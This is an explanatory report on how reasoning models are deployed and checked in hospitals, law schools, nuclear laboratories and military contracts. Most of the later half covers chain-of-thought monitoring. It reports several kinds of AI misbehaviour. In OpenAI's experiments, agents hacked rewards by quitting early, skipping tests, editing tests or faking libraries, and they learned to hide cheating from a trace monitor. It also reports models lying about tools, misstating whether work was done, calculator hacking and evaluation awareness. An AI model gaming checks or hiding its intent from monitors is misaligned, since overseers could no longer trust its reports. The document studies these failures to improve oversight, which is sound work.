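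Evidence from live patients is coming more slowly. Clinical trials of AMIE, Google's conversational diagnostic system, are under way, according to the Massachusetts Medical Society's *Towards a Medical Superintelligence*. In early results, patients often preferred AMIE, and it performed about as well as primary care physicians. These results don't show whether patients recover sooner or suffer fewer errors when their doctors use such a system.

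Hospitals are also poorly prepared to check these systems' performance themselves. The National Academy of Medicine's *The Opportunity Cost of Market Narratives in Health Care AI* argues that few institutions can track a system's performance over time or say how large a drop would make them reassess it. It adds that almost none have clear lines of accountability.

Rodman told Narang that the most obvious use for the technology is to warn doctors early that they may be heading in the wrong direction. This design is attractive because doctors work as usual and get an alert only when the model's conclusion differs from theirs. It depends on the model reaching its conclusion independently, but a patient's record is full of other people's opinions, which could influence the model's output.

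### How a doctor's first opinion steers the model

Lopez and colleagues measured how much those opinions affect models' answers. They gave 61 case records from the *New England Journal of Medicine* to 21 versions of eight models, including GPT-5 at several reasoning settings. Each model first worked from the case alone. It then received the same case with a clinician's list of diagnoses and next steps, and an instruction to do its own analysis anyway. In one condition, the list contained the right diagnosis. In the other, which the team calls adversarial, the right diagnosis was missing and some of the next steps were harmful. The team ran every case 20 times.

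At least three diagnoses matched the expert's list in 66% of runs without the expert's opinion and 94% with it. For next steps, the figure rose from 20% to 54%. Good input helped every model, and the right diagnosis appeared on its list 20 percentage points more often on average. Lopez and colleagues acknowledge that some of that gain is copying, because the right answer was in the text the model was given.

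Misleading input lowered accuracy by 5 points on average, and by 30 for GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model. GPT-5 lost 10 points with reasoning switched off and 2 to 4 at its higher settings. Reasoning protected less against dangerous advice. Physicians rated how much harm each wrong step could do, up to death. GPT-5 on its highest setting repeated 26% of the potentially fatal steps at least once in 20 runs, compared with 78% for GPT-4o.

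The team also had a simulated clinician dispute each model's diagnosis. The table gives the share of runs in which the model abandoned its diagnosis.

| Model | Was wrong, clinician argued for the right diagnosis | Was right, clinician argued for a plausible wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 97% |
| GPT-5, no reasoning | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-5, highest reasoning setting | 26% | 6% |

GPT-4o agrees with almost anyone, so its agreement is no evidence that a doctor is right. GPT-5 with reasoning is much harder to mislead but also much harder to correct, so a doctor who has spotted its mistake gains little by arguing with it. Lopez and colleagues suggest using such a model for a separate second opinion rather than as a partner in discussion.

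These were scripted exchanges about published cases, and real doctors' messages are less tidy. But the team found a similar shift with GPT-4o on data from an earlier experiment in clinician–AI collaboration. The share of runs with at least three shared diagnoses rose from 8% to 79%.

Two simple remedies helped, but neither fully solved the problem. Adding a sentence that said the clinician was unsure restored most of the lost accuracy in the three models tested, and kept the benefit of good advice. Running each case 20 times and keeping only the steps that appeared in most runs cut the share of potentially fatal steps repeated from 32% to 5%, averaged over all the models, and kept 73% of the helpful steps. For GPT-5 without reasoning, cautionary wording did not reliably reduce the repetition of potentially fatal advice.

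In the Boston experiment, part of o1's rise from 67% to 82% may come from reading other doctors' conclusions. The text it read included the emergency doctor's thinking from the second moment onwards, and the admitting team's assessment by the third. The two physicians had the same help and also improved. Triage is the fairest test of what o1 adds, although even there it could read the nurse's presumptive diagnosis.

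Angelo also describes a separate study in which 67% of physicians who had first advised against treatment changed their minds after an AI system recommended it. That is good news only if the system was right, which the percentage doesn't show. In an earlier study of the six unpublished cases, GPT-4 alone scored 92%, while doctors who could consult it scored 76%, so those doctors seem to have left much of its advice unused. An August essay in *JAMA* argued that AI alone may come to outperform physicians who use it, at least in some parts of medicine, according to Physicians Practice's *AI alone may outperform your care team by 2030* (2026). Doctors can evidently rely on a model too much or too little, and a hospital needs to know which its own doctors do.

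### What a hospital has to measure

Overrides, the cases in which a doctor rejects the model's suggestion, are the easiest thing to count, but the count means little by itself. If doctors reject 3% of suggestions, the model may be excellent or the doctors may have stopped reading them. The hospital has to follow patients to a final diagnosis, whether the doctor accepted or rejected the suggestion, and measure how often doctors rightly rejected it and how often they wrongly accepted it. This requires a record of each doctor's opinion from before they saw the model's answer.

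Detecting missed diagnoses requires the longest follow-up, because a patient whose condition was missed may go home and return a week later, or go to another hospital. It also requires many patients. Suppose one emergency patient in 50 has a dangerous condition and the model misses it one time in ten. A thousand patients would include 20 with the condition and about two misses, too few to tell whether a new version of the model misses it twice as often. A hospital could pool its data with other hospitals that use the same version, or have specialists review every case in which a patient returned or died unexpectedly.

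Unnecessary tests are easier to see in the hospital's billing records than in the model's output. The hospital can compare scans, biopsies and referrals per patient, along with any complications, between similar patients seen with and without the model. A model that finds one more case of a rare disease but leads to biopsies for 50 healthy people could do net harm even as its accuracy improves.

The last thing to measure is how much of the model's agreement with the doctor is independent of the doctor's diagnosis. Suppose a doctor is right in 70% of cases, and so is a model working alone. If they make their mistakes independently, and name the same wrong diagnosis in a third of the cases where both are wrong, then a diagnosis they agree on is right about 94% of the time. If the model simply repeats the doctor's diagnosis, they always agree and the diagnosis is still right only 70% of the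 time, but the agreement looks the same on the screen. Real cases fall somewhere in between, since cases that are hard for the doctor tend to be hard for the model too.

A hospital can check whether the model is following the doctors' assessments without seeing its reasoning trace. On a sample of cases, it can run the model once on the record with those assessments removed and once on the full record, then count how often the answer moves towards the doctor's. Lopez and colleagues used essentially this comparison. In everyday use, the simplest safeguard is to have the doctor and the model each record an opinion before either sees the other's.

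## Reasoning models in courts, government and finance

Lawyers, officials and analysts often get no signal that a model's answer was wrong, whereas a hospital that follows its patients will eventually learn of many errors because the patients get worse or come back. An invented precedent looks just like a real one, and a mistaken forecast may guide policy for years before it proves wrong. Judging such a use requires knowing what the model is allowed to decide, who can read its reasoning trace, who checks its output, and how an error would be discovered.

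The most reliable measurements come from an experiment with law students. Los Alamos National Laboratory has confirmed that it runs o3 for national security research, but its announcement includes no accuracy figures. Contracts and court records describe the US military's dealings with OpenAI and Anthropic in more detail, but they don't show that the models involved are reasoning models.

### Law students with o1-preview

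Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Lawyering*, describe what they call the first randomised trial of a reasoning model in legal work. They gave 127 students at the law schools of Minnesota and Michigan six assignments, including analysing a complaint (the document that opens a lawsuit), writing a persuasive letter and drafting a non-disclosure agreement. Each student did two assignments without AI, two with o1-preview and two with Vincent AI, according to Law360's *Newer AI Chatbots May Improve Law Student Performance*.

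Vincent AI, a commercial product from vLex, uses retrieval-augmented generation. It searches a collection of legal sources and passes the relevant texts to a language model, which bases its answer on them. The researchers assigned the tools at random and graded the students' work for accuracy, analysis, organisation, clarity and professionalism, according to Law Quadrangle (2025), the magazine of Michigan's law school. The graders did not know which tool a student had used.

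The table gives results from the March 2025 draft, as reported in LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025).

| Compared with no AI | o1-preview | Vincent AI |
|---|---|---|
| Quality, in four of the six tasks | 10% to 28% higher | 8% to 15% higher |
| Time taken, in five of the six tasks | 12% to 28% less | 14% to 37% less |
| Productivity | 34% to 140% higher | 38% to 115% higher |

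The productivity figures are the hardest to interpret. If a piece of work is 28% better and takes 28% less time, quality per minute rises by about 78%. The much larger figure of 140% must come from a different calculation, perhaps an average of each student's ratio, which a few very fast students could raise. The published article gives a range of 50% to 130% for the significant gains.

The quality gains were mostly in clarity, organisation and professionalism, though students using o1-preview also produced deeper analysis in three of the six assignments. Neither tool improved accuracy consistently, but o1-preview made students more accurate when they analysed the complaint, a single document that the researchers supplied. Neither tool improved the non-disclosure agreement, the only transactional task. A supervising lawyer who takes polish as a sign of care could therefore trust the AI-assisted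 work too much.

The researchers also counted hallucinations, or made-up facts and sources. They found 11 in the work done with o1-preview, 3 with Vincent AI and 4 without AI, according to a passage quoted in vLex's *Ready for Primetime* (2025). vLex advertised that its product, Vincent AI, had beaten even the students working without AI, but the difference between 3 and 4 is too small to be meaningful. The gap between 11 and 4 could also be due to chance.

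If every student finished, each condition produced about 254 pieces of work, so o1-preview's rate was roughly one hallucination for every 23 pieces. This counts only hallucinations that remained after the students checked their work. At that rate, a firm that sent out 20 such documents a week would send out nearly one hallucination a week.

In the trial, the students used o1-preview but chose what to submit themselves. They could not read its trace, but a trace is a poor tool for catching invented cases anyway, because a model can cite a case that doesn't exist without expressing any doubt in its steps. A lawyer can check whether a case exists in a minute or two by looking it up in a legal database. Retrieval makes this easier because she can open the source that the answer relies on, although she still has to check that the source supports the argument.

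Researchers found the errors because they graded every submission. In a lawsuit, the opposing lawyer has a strong reason to look up each citation, but no opponent checks a judge's decision before it takes effect. The losing party can appeal, but an appeal costs money and takes months, and the party may not be able to tell from the written judgment that a model shaped it. If a court used a reasoning model to draft decisions, it could use the safeguard suggested for emergency departments and have the judge record a provisional view before reading the draft. The trial can't show how judges would behave, because it tested students doing lawyers' work with a model that OpenAI has since replaced.

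### o3 on a classified supercomputer

In early 2025 OpenAI agreed to install "o1 or another o-series model" on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, one of the US nuclear weapons laboratories. OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* describes it as a shared resource for researchers at Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia.

On 28 August 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that Venado had moved to a classified network and was running o3. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees the three laboratories, announced the launch the same day in *NNSA's Los Alamos National Laboratory launches frontier AI models* (2025), but referred only to "o-series reasoning models". Los Alamos also said that the national laboratories regularly use OpenAI models for hundreds of applications, but that figure covers all OpenAI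 models, not just o3 on Venado. It is unclear how heavily researchers use o3 on Venado.

Los Alamos said Venado's uses include studying ageing plutonium and protecting against biological threats. The agency's acting head, Teresa Robbins, also spoke of using the laboratories' computing power to analyse diagnostic data, design experiments and improve how facilities are run. Most of this is research, where a scientist can repeat a calculation before anyone acts on it. Models used to help run facilities could affect operations more directly, but it is unclear from the announcement whether they are allowed to make changes or only advise.

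Plutonium ages over decades, so a wrong prediction could go unnoticed for a long time. To find the error sooner, the laboratory would need new measurements or a separate calculation by people who had not seen o3's answer.

On Venado, unlike in OpenAI's public service, o3 generates its trace inside the laboratory's own classified network. The software that OpenAI supplied with the model determines whether researchers can read the trace. Los Alamos did not say whether they can, or who monitors the system, when it announced the launch.

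OpenAI's retirement of o3 from its public service in December 2026 need not affect a copy on an isolated machine. If Los Alamos keeps using its copy, it will have a stable model that it can test repeatedly. But fewer and fewer people outside the laboratory will be studying o3, so the laboratory will have to find more of the remaining faults itself.

### OpenAI's terms with the Pentagon

The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI in July 2025. The companies were to build prototypes for purposes ranging from logistics to "warfighting". On 27 February 2026 OpenAI agreed to extend its work to classified networks. The next day it published *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), in which it defended the deal and quoted some of its clauses but did not name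 any model.

OpenAI lists three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons and no high-stakes automated decisions. The clause it quotes on weapons and decisions is narrower. It prohibits a model from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control, and from making other high-stakes decisions only where those same rules require a person's approval.

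OpenAI argues that later rule changes would not loosen the contract, because the contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today. The quoted text partly supports this, since it gives a date for the department's directive on autonomous weapons (25 January 2023) but not for the law, regulation or policy that determines when human control is required.

The company also points out that its models run only in the cloud, and argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board. Running only in the cloud limits what the weapon itself can do, but a model in a data centre can still contribute to a lethal decision. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that US Central Command used Anthropic's models for "target identification" in Iran. In such a case, whether a person checks each target, and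 how long that person has, matters more than where the model runs.

OpenAI says it runs its own safeguards to enforce the red lines. These include classifiers, programs that sort text into categories such as permitted and forbidden, which OpenAI can update. Engineers with security clearances help the government use the system, and cleared safety researchers are "in the loop". OpenAI does not explain what these researchers can read, and the post does not mention reasoning traces.

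The contract probably contains some of the answers, but the public can't read them. The Intercept obtained more than 400 pages of contract documents through a lawsuit. In the February amendment, the government blacked out the entire section headed "System Oversight". Another clause allows OpenAI's engineers to work in "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands. The documents released for Google and xAI have no oversight section. That is weak evidence that the companies' terms differ, because the government had not yet released Google's and xAI's agreements for classified networks. In March, when critics asked for the wording of OpenAI's deal, a company representative replied that she was not obligated to share it, according to The Intercept (2026).

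One released document defines "OpenAI Mission Models" as models for national security that have "minimal refusal rates". The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that a government lawyer first confirmed that this was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation. OpenAI says that it rejected the wording and that the document was a draft. The department says the phrase appears in no active contract. Outsiders can't confirm either statement because the text under the matching heading in the February amendment is blacked out.

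The wording matters for monitoring because when a model refuses a request, the user notices and may complain, and there is a record that a reviewer can find. If a model refuses less often, reviewers need another way to find the requests they should check.

### What Anthropic cannot see

Anthropic's negotiations with the department broke down in February 2026. The company would not drop its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, and the government declared it a supply chain risk. Anthropic sued, and on 27 August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled the designation unlawful in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

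The order describes how the department uses Claude Gov, Anthropic's models for national security customers. It does not identify them as reasoning models, but the access problem it describes would apply to any model. The table compares that arrangement with OpenAI's description of its own arrangement.

| | OpenAI's agreement | Claude Gov |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring program | OpenAI runs and updates classifiers | A program records risk scores for prompts and cannot intervene |
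| What the developer can see | Cleared staff are "in the loop"; no details published | Neither the prompts nor the risk scores |
| Changes after deployment | OpenAI can update its safeguards | Anthropic cannot alter the model or shut it down |
| Enforcement of the developer's limits | Contract and OpenAI's safeguards | Contract only |

The evidence for the right-hand column is stronger. OpenAI was defending a controversial deal in public, and outsiders cannot inspect the system. Anthropic also had an interest in its account, because the government had accused it of being able to sabotage operations. But the government had strong reason to contradict that account in court and produced no evidence against it. The government stopped arguing that Anthropic could interfere with a running model and argued instead that the company might supply a "poisoned" new version.

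In April, Anthropic told a federal appeals court in Washington that it had no "kill switch" and no visibility into its models once the Pentagon deployed them, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). The Intercept reports that when Bloomberg News asked the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether its tools had played a part in an airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know. The company had no access to the prompts, so it could not have checked.

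The department and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before they approve it. They give it prompts that imitate real work and compare its behaviour with human responses and with baselines for the model. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests. The tests can catch a model that is generally poor at a task, but they can't cover every situation that arises later in an operation.

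### Monitoring inside an isolated network

A developer can watch for faults and misuse across its customers only if their prompts and the model's answers pass through its servers. On a classified network, this text has to stay on the network, as does the reasoning trace, which is often more sensitive than the answer because the model restates the question and works through the details. The developer can install a classifier there, but its alerts are likely to be classified too, so someone with the right clearance and the authority to act has to read them. The risk scores for Claude Gov are useful only if someone in the government does this.

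What the program examines also matters. A risk score for a prompt may show that a user asked for something forbidden, but it would not show that a permitted question got a wrong answer. OpenAI says its classifiers verify that nobody crosses its red lines, so they too check how the model is used. Neither would flag a confident mistake in response to an analyst's legitimate question. To catch that mistake, a monitor needs the output and the source material, and preferably the trace as well.

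Corrections from Anthropic reach the department slowly. Suppose Anthropic learned from its commercial customers that Claude misreads a certain kind of document. It could warn the department but not repair the deployed copy. It would have to train a replacement, which the department would test before using. Until then, users would need to know about the fault and work around it.

Developers learn about some faults from user complaints. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. After hearing about the problem, Anthropic worked with the agency and other companies to fix it. Users notice a refusal at once, but they are unlikely to report a mistaken analysis that seems plausible. On a classified network, even a user who spots the mistake may not be allowed to describe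 it to the developer.

Isolation helps investigators because a deployed Claude model doesn't change by itself. If the department kept the full record, it can rerun the case after an accident, as a hospital can with its own copy of R1. For a reasoning model, that record should include the trace, because a second run may produce different steps.

Most of the work therefore falls to people inside the network. They could read all the cases that a program flags, plus a random sample of the rest. A random sample is good for finding common faults but often misses rare ones. If 1% of answers contain a certain fault, a reviewer who checks 200 of them at random has about a 13% chance of missing it completely. If only 0.1% contain it, the chance is about 82%. For rare but severe errors, such as a wrongly identified target, sampling cannot replace an independent check of every case before anyone acts.

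The reviewers also need some independence from the people they review. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that letting developers report the risks of their own products creates a conflict of interest, and that independent assessment would serve the public better. A military command that reviews its own use of a model has a similar conflict. An outside inspector with a security clearance could examine the logs on site and leave with only what is safe to release, such as the number of cases reviewed and errors found. The developer could use even these counts to tell whether a new version of the model performed worse.

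### City offices and banks

Local government and finance involve less secrecy, but errors there can be just as hard to see. A hypothetical city office that runs R1 on its own servers to sort applications for housing aid could read and store every trace, as hospitals that run R1 locally can, but applicants would see only the decision. If R1 misread an income figure and a clerk approved its recommendation without opening the file, the error would be discovered only if the applicant appealed, and people who need housing aid may not have the time or help to do so.

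A bank that used a reasoning model to advise on loans would see when borrowers defaulted, but not whether the people it refused would have repaid. The model could therefore look accurate in the bank's records even if the bank was turning away many good customers. Reading the model's traces might expose an obvious misreading of an application, but it would not show how often refusals were wrong. To estimate that, the bank could have loan officers decide a random sample of applications without seeing the model's advice, lend to everyone they approve, and track the repayment rate among borrowers the model would have refused.

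## How reading the traces of o1 and o3 became evidence of misconduct

A loan officer can check a model's trace against an application to see whether the model misread the applicant's income, but no document will show whether it misled her on purpose. Developers still treat traces as evidence of intent, in the limited sense that a trace contains a plan that the model then carries out. The case for this rests partly on how language models work and partly on an experiment that OpenAI published in March 2025, which also showed how a developer can ruin this evidence through training.

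### Why a model might write down its plans

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, give two reasons to expect traces to reveal misbehaviour, which they call necessity and propensity. They work at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, the UK AI Security Institute and other organisations, and wrote in their own names.

Necessity means that the model cannot do the task without written steps. Nearly all leading language models are Transformers, in which the computation for each token runs upwards through a fixed stack of layers. A result computed near the top can get back to the bottom only if the model writes it down as a token and reads that token at the next step. A calculation with too many successive steps for one trip through the layers therefore has to go through the trace, much as most people need paper to multiply two six-digit numbers. If stealing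 data or sabotaging a program takes that much planning, some of the planning must appear in the trace.

Korbak and colleagues acknowledge gaps in this argument. A model could use ordinary words with private meanings, although its training on human text makes that unlikely by default. It could write out the harmless part of its reasoning and do the incriminating part inside its layers. Some harmful acts also need hardly any reasoning. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, found that a monitor can miss what influenced an answer even when the model needed its trace to reach that answer.

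Propensity means that models often write down their plans when they don't need to. Korbak and colleagues quote an agent that had obeyed instructions planted on a web page: "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". An agent can make a bank transfer without writing that sentence first. Writing plans down is only a habit, so later training could remove it.

Nobody knows how much of monitoring's success so far depends on models needing to write out their reasoning, and how much on their merely tending to. The difference matters most when a trace shows no sign of misconduct. Such a trace is some evidence that no misconduct occurred if the misconduct would have required long written reasoning, but it proves little if the model could have done it without writing any. Even then, a trace that does describe misconduct is worth investigating.

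Reasoning models are also under less pressure to write for an audience than older chat models that were asked to think step by step. A chat model's steps are part of its reply, so they have to be as polite and harmless as the rest of it. Developers can leave a reasoning model's steps ungraded, and OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) compares the trace to a private space where the model can think without punishment.

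### GPT-4o as the monitor

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, gives the full account of the March 2025 experiment. The monitored agent, from the same family as o1 and o3-mini, was OpenAI's most capable model at the time. It worked on code repositories and received a reward when all the unit tests passed.

During training, the model found two ways to earn the reward without doing the work. One exploited a bug that let it quit before all the tests had run, and the other made the testing software skip them. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in how the developer scores the model. Both tricks soon spread to nearly every task. They left recognisable strings in the code, so the team could find them with a text search and use the results as an answer key.

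The team used GPT-4o with the same instructions for two versions of the monitor. One version received only the agent's actions and outputs, and the other also received the agent's trace.

| | Actions and outputs only | With the trace |
|---|---|---|
| Recall, quitting early | 40% | 93% |
| Recall, skipping tests | 80% | 97% |
| Recall, both tricks together | 60% | 95% |
| Precision, both tricks together | 81% | 77% |

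Out of 100 cases of cheating, the monitor would miss 40 without the trace and 5 with it. The reported precision is probably too low both with and without the trace. The monitor was told to flag any kind of cheating, but the answer key covered only two tricks, so a correct flag for any other trick counted as an error.

The monitor ran while the agent was training, and the team used its alerts to find and fix bugs in the tasks. It flagged the skipped tests before the researchers noticed them. It also flagged rarer tricks, such as decompiling leftover files that contained the solution, or writing a fake version of a software library to override its checks. The team had no ground-truth labels for these rarer tricks. Baker and colleagues write that they found few hacks the monitor missed but had not searched systematically, so the 95% figure applies only to two crude and very common tricks.

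GPT-4o was much weaker at programming than the agent it monitored, which is encouraging for any organisation that wants to supervise a powerful model with an older one it trusts. The gap also suggests that the trace helped because GPT-4o could detect a written plan to cheat even where it might not have been able to analyse the code.

In this experiment, a reviewer who read in the trace about a plan to skip the tests could open the code file and check whether the agent had skipped them. A bank or hospital would need a similar record of actions before it could treat a suspicious trace as proof.

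### What happened when OpenAI penalised the traces

A developer whose monitor can recognise a plan to cheat might lower the model's reward whenever the monitor raises an alarm. Baker and colleagues tried this with a less advanced model, and this time the monitor, GPT-4o, saw only the trace. They told the model not to edit the tests but left it able to do so. An attempt counted as cheating if the code passed the edited tests but failed the original ones.

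Without a penalty, the agent cheated more as training went on and wrote openly about doing so. By halfway through, the monitor was catching almost every case. A second agent earned its reward only if it passed the tests without triggering the monitor. It produced more honest solutions and cheated less, but still cheated at a significant rate, and the monitor's recall fell to nearly zero. The trace about the miscounting program, which barely mentioned changing the test, came from this agent.

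This happened because an agent can avoid the penalty either by no longer cheating or by no longer writing about it, and the training reinforces both. At first, the penalty brought only benefits. The team noticed the later harm because they had a separate way to count cheating. In ordinary training, a developer would see fewer alarms and could easily conclude that the model had improved.

The team also tried using the monitor as a filter. The agent produced up to 32 solutions to a problem, and the filter accepted the first one that didn't trigger the monitor. Midway through training, the agent without the penalty often produced no solution that passed the filter, which is inconvenient but safe. The penalised agent always produced one that passed, but from about a quarter of the way through training, the share of its accepted solutions that were cheats rose quickly.

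These cheats were simple, and more elaborate ones might be hard to carry out without writing about them. Baker and colleagues expect models to get better at cheating without writing about it as they grow more capable.

### Why a developer should leave traces alone

OpenAI concluded that developers should not put strong training pressure directly on traces. A trace is useful as evidence because the developer hasn't rewarded the model for making it look good. With that reward, a trace may look innocent only because the model was trained to make it look that way.

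Leaving traces alone has a price, which Baker and colleagues call a monitorability tax. A developer may have to release a slightly less capable model, or one that costs more to run, to keep the traces readable. The pressure can also arrive indirectly:

- A penalty for long traces saves money but encourages the model to do more of its reasoning inside the layers.
- Rewards for acceptable answers can affect the trace too, because the same parameters produce both.
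- If users see traces or summaries and then rate the replies, their ratings can favour models whose reasoning merely looks good.
- Repairing only the flaws that a monitor finds leaves the better-hidden forms of cheating in place for the next training run.

OpenAI had done the last of these in its own training. Baker and colleagues had found no evidence that this caused harm, but they thought the effect was worth studying.

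This reasoning also supports OpenAI's practice of hiding traces from customers. If the company showed the original text, it would have to make that text follow its content rules, and training the model to comply might teach it to conceal things. Showing a separate summary avoids the need for that training. The hospital using o1 therefore cannot read the trace, partly so that OpenAI can keep relying on it. Korbak and colleagues considered whether developers should show traces to users, who could then report problems, but made no recommendation.

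They also warn against an absolute ban on training that shapes the reasoning trace. Such training might make models much safer, and a ban would not help if developers moved to designs that reason in internal numbers and write little or nothing.

### Deception rates in system cards

A system card is a developer's report on a new model's tests and risks. *Openai o1 model research safety alignment*, a repost of an article from The Verge that cites OpenAI's card, reports that in about 0.38% of cases o1-preview gave information that its trace indicated was probably false, such as an invented reference. Baker and colleagues report that the card for the full o1 also describes monitoring the model's traces for deceptive reasoning.

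This rate counts disagreements between the trace and the answer, so it leaves out every false statement that the model made without writing down any doubt. The count of hallucinations in the law students' work included invented facts whatever the trace contained. A model could score well on OpenAI's measure and still invent many cases.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, published in August 2025, described monitoring the model's traces in real use for deception and harmful intent. AEI's *Reading the Mind of the Machine* (2025) called this the first explicit statement of its kind by a leading developer. However, Baker and colleagues had written in March that monitoring the traces of released models was already standard among AI laboratories.

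Comparing o3 with GPT-5 on production traffic, the conversations of real users, means running a monitor on both models' responses and measuring the share it flags as deceptive. If GPT-5's share is lower, it may deceive users less often, or its traces may contain less evidence of deception. Suppose both models deceive users in 2% of responses, but the monitor catches 90% of the cases from one and 45% from the other. Ignoring false alarms, it would flag 1.8% of the first model's responses and 0.9% of the second's, so the second would appear to deceive users half as often.

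In *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests models for deception, found that GPT-5 deceived less often than o3. In invented situations, GPT-5 sometimes submitted falsified measurements to auditors or used tools it had promised to avoid. Such tests can reveal what a model is capable of, but they are a poor guide to how often an ordinary user will meet the behaviour. The model may also recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness.

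A later OpenAI study found from GPT-5.2's traces that the model thought it was in an alignment test in about 27% of runs in one suite of deception tests, compared with about 0.02% of real conversations.

### Calculator hacking

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, also describes a form of deception that OpenAI wasn't tracking when it released GPT-5.1. The model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for information. Williams and colleagues call this calculator hacking. OpenAI later added it to the deception tests in the card for GPT-5.4, under the name "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations".

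To find such surprises earlier, Williams and colleagues take real conversations with an existing model, remove identifying details, and cut each one off after a user's message. The unreleased model writes the next reply. An automated audit searches these replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and GPT-5 Thinking then grades the replies for each known kind. For deceptive behaviour, the grader also reads the model's reasoning trace. After the release, the team applies the same grading to the model's replies to real users.

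Williams and colleagues say this audit would have exposed calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release. They established this after the release and for only one, fairly common behaviour, so it is weak evidence that the audit would find the next unexpected behaviour.

The table gives results for four kinds of behaviour, as flagged replies per 100,000.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in real use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in real use |
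|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 2 | 35 |
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Misrepresenting work completion | 256 | 281 | 259 |
| Fabricated facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |

The forecast correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would lie about tools three times as often as GPT-5.2. It also predicted that calculator hacking would become less common, but the rate tripled to about one reply in 2,800. Williams and colleagues attribute this error mainly to differences between the simulation and the live service, which they say they have since addressed.

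The method is meant to inform release decisions, but the forecasts in the table could not have informed the release of GPT-5.4 because the team revised them afterward, though before looking at the results. An earlier set of forecasts predated the release.

The rates also leave out much high-stakes use. The team excluded ChatGPT Enterprise, the API and conversations with attached files, and included only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. A hospital that uses GPT-5.4 through the API can't assume it will see the same rates. Very rare failures may not appear at all, since a million simulated conversations would probably not include a catastrophe that happens once in ten million.

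Traces mattered less for these estimates than one might expect. Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of older ChatGPT conversations. For deceptive behaviours, forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.5 when the grader had the trace and 3.1 when it didn't, a difference that could be due to chance. Outside researchers can therefore make rough estimates without access to traces. Williams and colleagues expect the trace to matter more for some behaviours than for others.

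### What the laboratories recommended

All of these rates depend on a monitor's ability to recognise deception in a trace. Korbak and colleagues asked developers to measure that ability directly, and made three recommendations:

1. Develop standard tests of monitorability.
2. Publish the results in system cards, together with the methods and their limitations.
3. Consider the scores when deciding whether to train or release a model.

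If monitorability declined during training, a developer could release an earlier version of the model. A developer that chose a design without readable traces could explain the decision in the system card. Monitorability scores would be only one factor in such decisions. If a form of training greatly improved a model's behaviour but made its traces slightly less informative, the developer might reasonably accept the loss.

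They recommend trace monitoring only as an addition to other safety methods. They also note that a monitor's accuracy doesn't determine whether it prevents harm. A monitor with many false alarms may still be useful where it is easy to reject a response and generate another, while an accurate one may fail when a model or a person tries to evade it.

By April 2026, monitorability had a section of its own in OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5.

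### A score for monitorability

OpenAI published its tests in December 2025. Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, describe 13 evaluations of three types.

**Intervention tests** change something in the prompt and measure whether the monitor can tell that the change influenced the answer. In one medical test, the altered prompt includes the patient's own guess at the diagnosis. Hint tests, such as the one in which R1 usually failed to disclose the hint, are also intervention tests.

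**Process tests** use problems that can be solved in only a few known ways. In one, the model must calculate a particle's speed from how far it travelled and how long it lived. Experts listed three methods, each using particular results from relativity. If the model answers correctly, the monitor should find one of those methods in the trace.

In **outcome-property tests**, the monitor predicts something that researchers can verify in the result. For instance, a model that passes all the tests for an impossible coding task must have cheated.

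The score for outcome-property tests is the product of two rates:

*g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate*

The true positive rate is the monitor's recall. The true negative rate is the share of harmless cases it does not flag, or one minus the false positive rate. Suppose a model cheats in 40 of 200 attempts, and the monitor flags 36 of those 40 and 16 of the 160 honest attempts. Its recall is 36/40 = 0.9, its true negative rate is 144/160 = 0.9, and the score is their product, 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. A monitor that flips a coin scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and one that flags everything scores zero.

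Guan and colleagues chose this score because it doesn't depend on how often a model cheats. Suppose a second model cheats in 40 of 2,000 attempts and the monitor works equally well. The monitor flags 36 cheats and 196 honest attempts, so the score is still 0.81, but precision falls from 69% to 16%. A deployer planning how many people it needs to check alerts also has to know the precision, as the Guangzhou radiology department's experience showed.

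Intervention tests need an adjustment because nobody can tell which individual answers the intervention caused. Suppose a model gives a certain diagnosis in 20% of runs without the patient's opinion and in 80% with it. The opinion must then account for at least (80 − 20)/80, or 75%, of the cases where the model gives that diagnosis with the opinion present. If the monitor flags 60% of all those cases, its recall is counted as 60/75, or 0.8. The final score is this recall multiplied by the geometric mean of the true negative rates with and without the opinion, which gives 0.72 if both rates are 0.9.

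Process tests are scored on recall alone because the researchers have no reliable negative cases. A wrong answer may come from correct reasoning followed by an arithmetic error.

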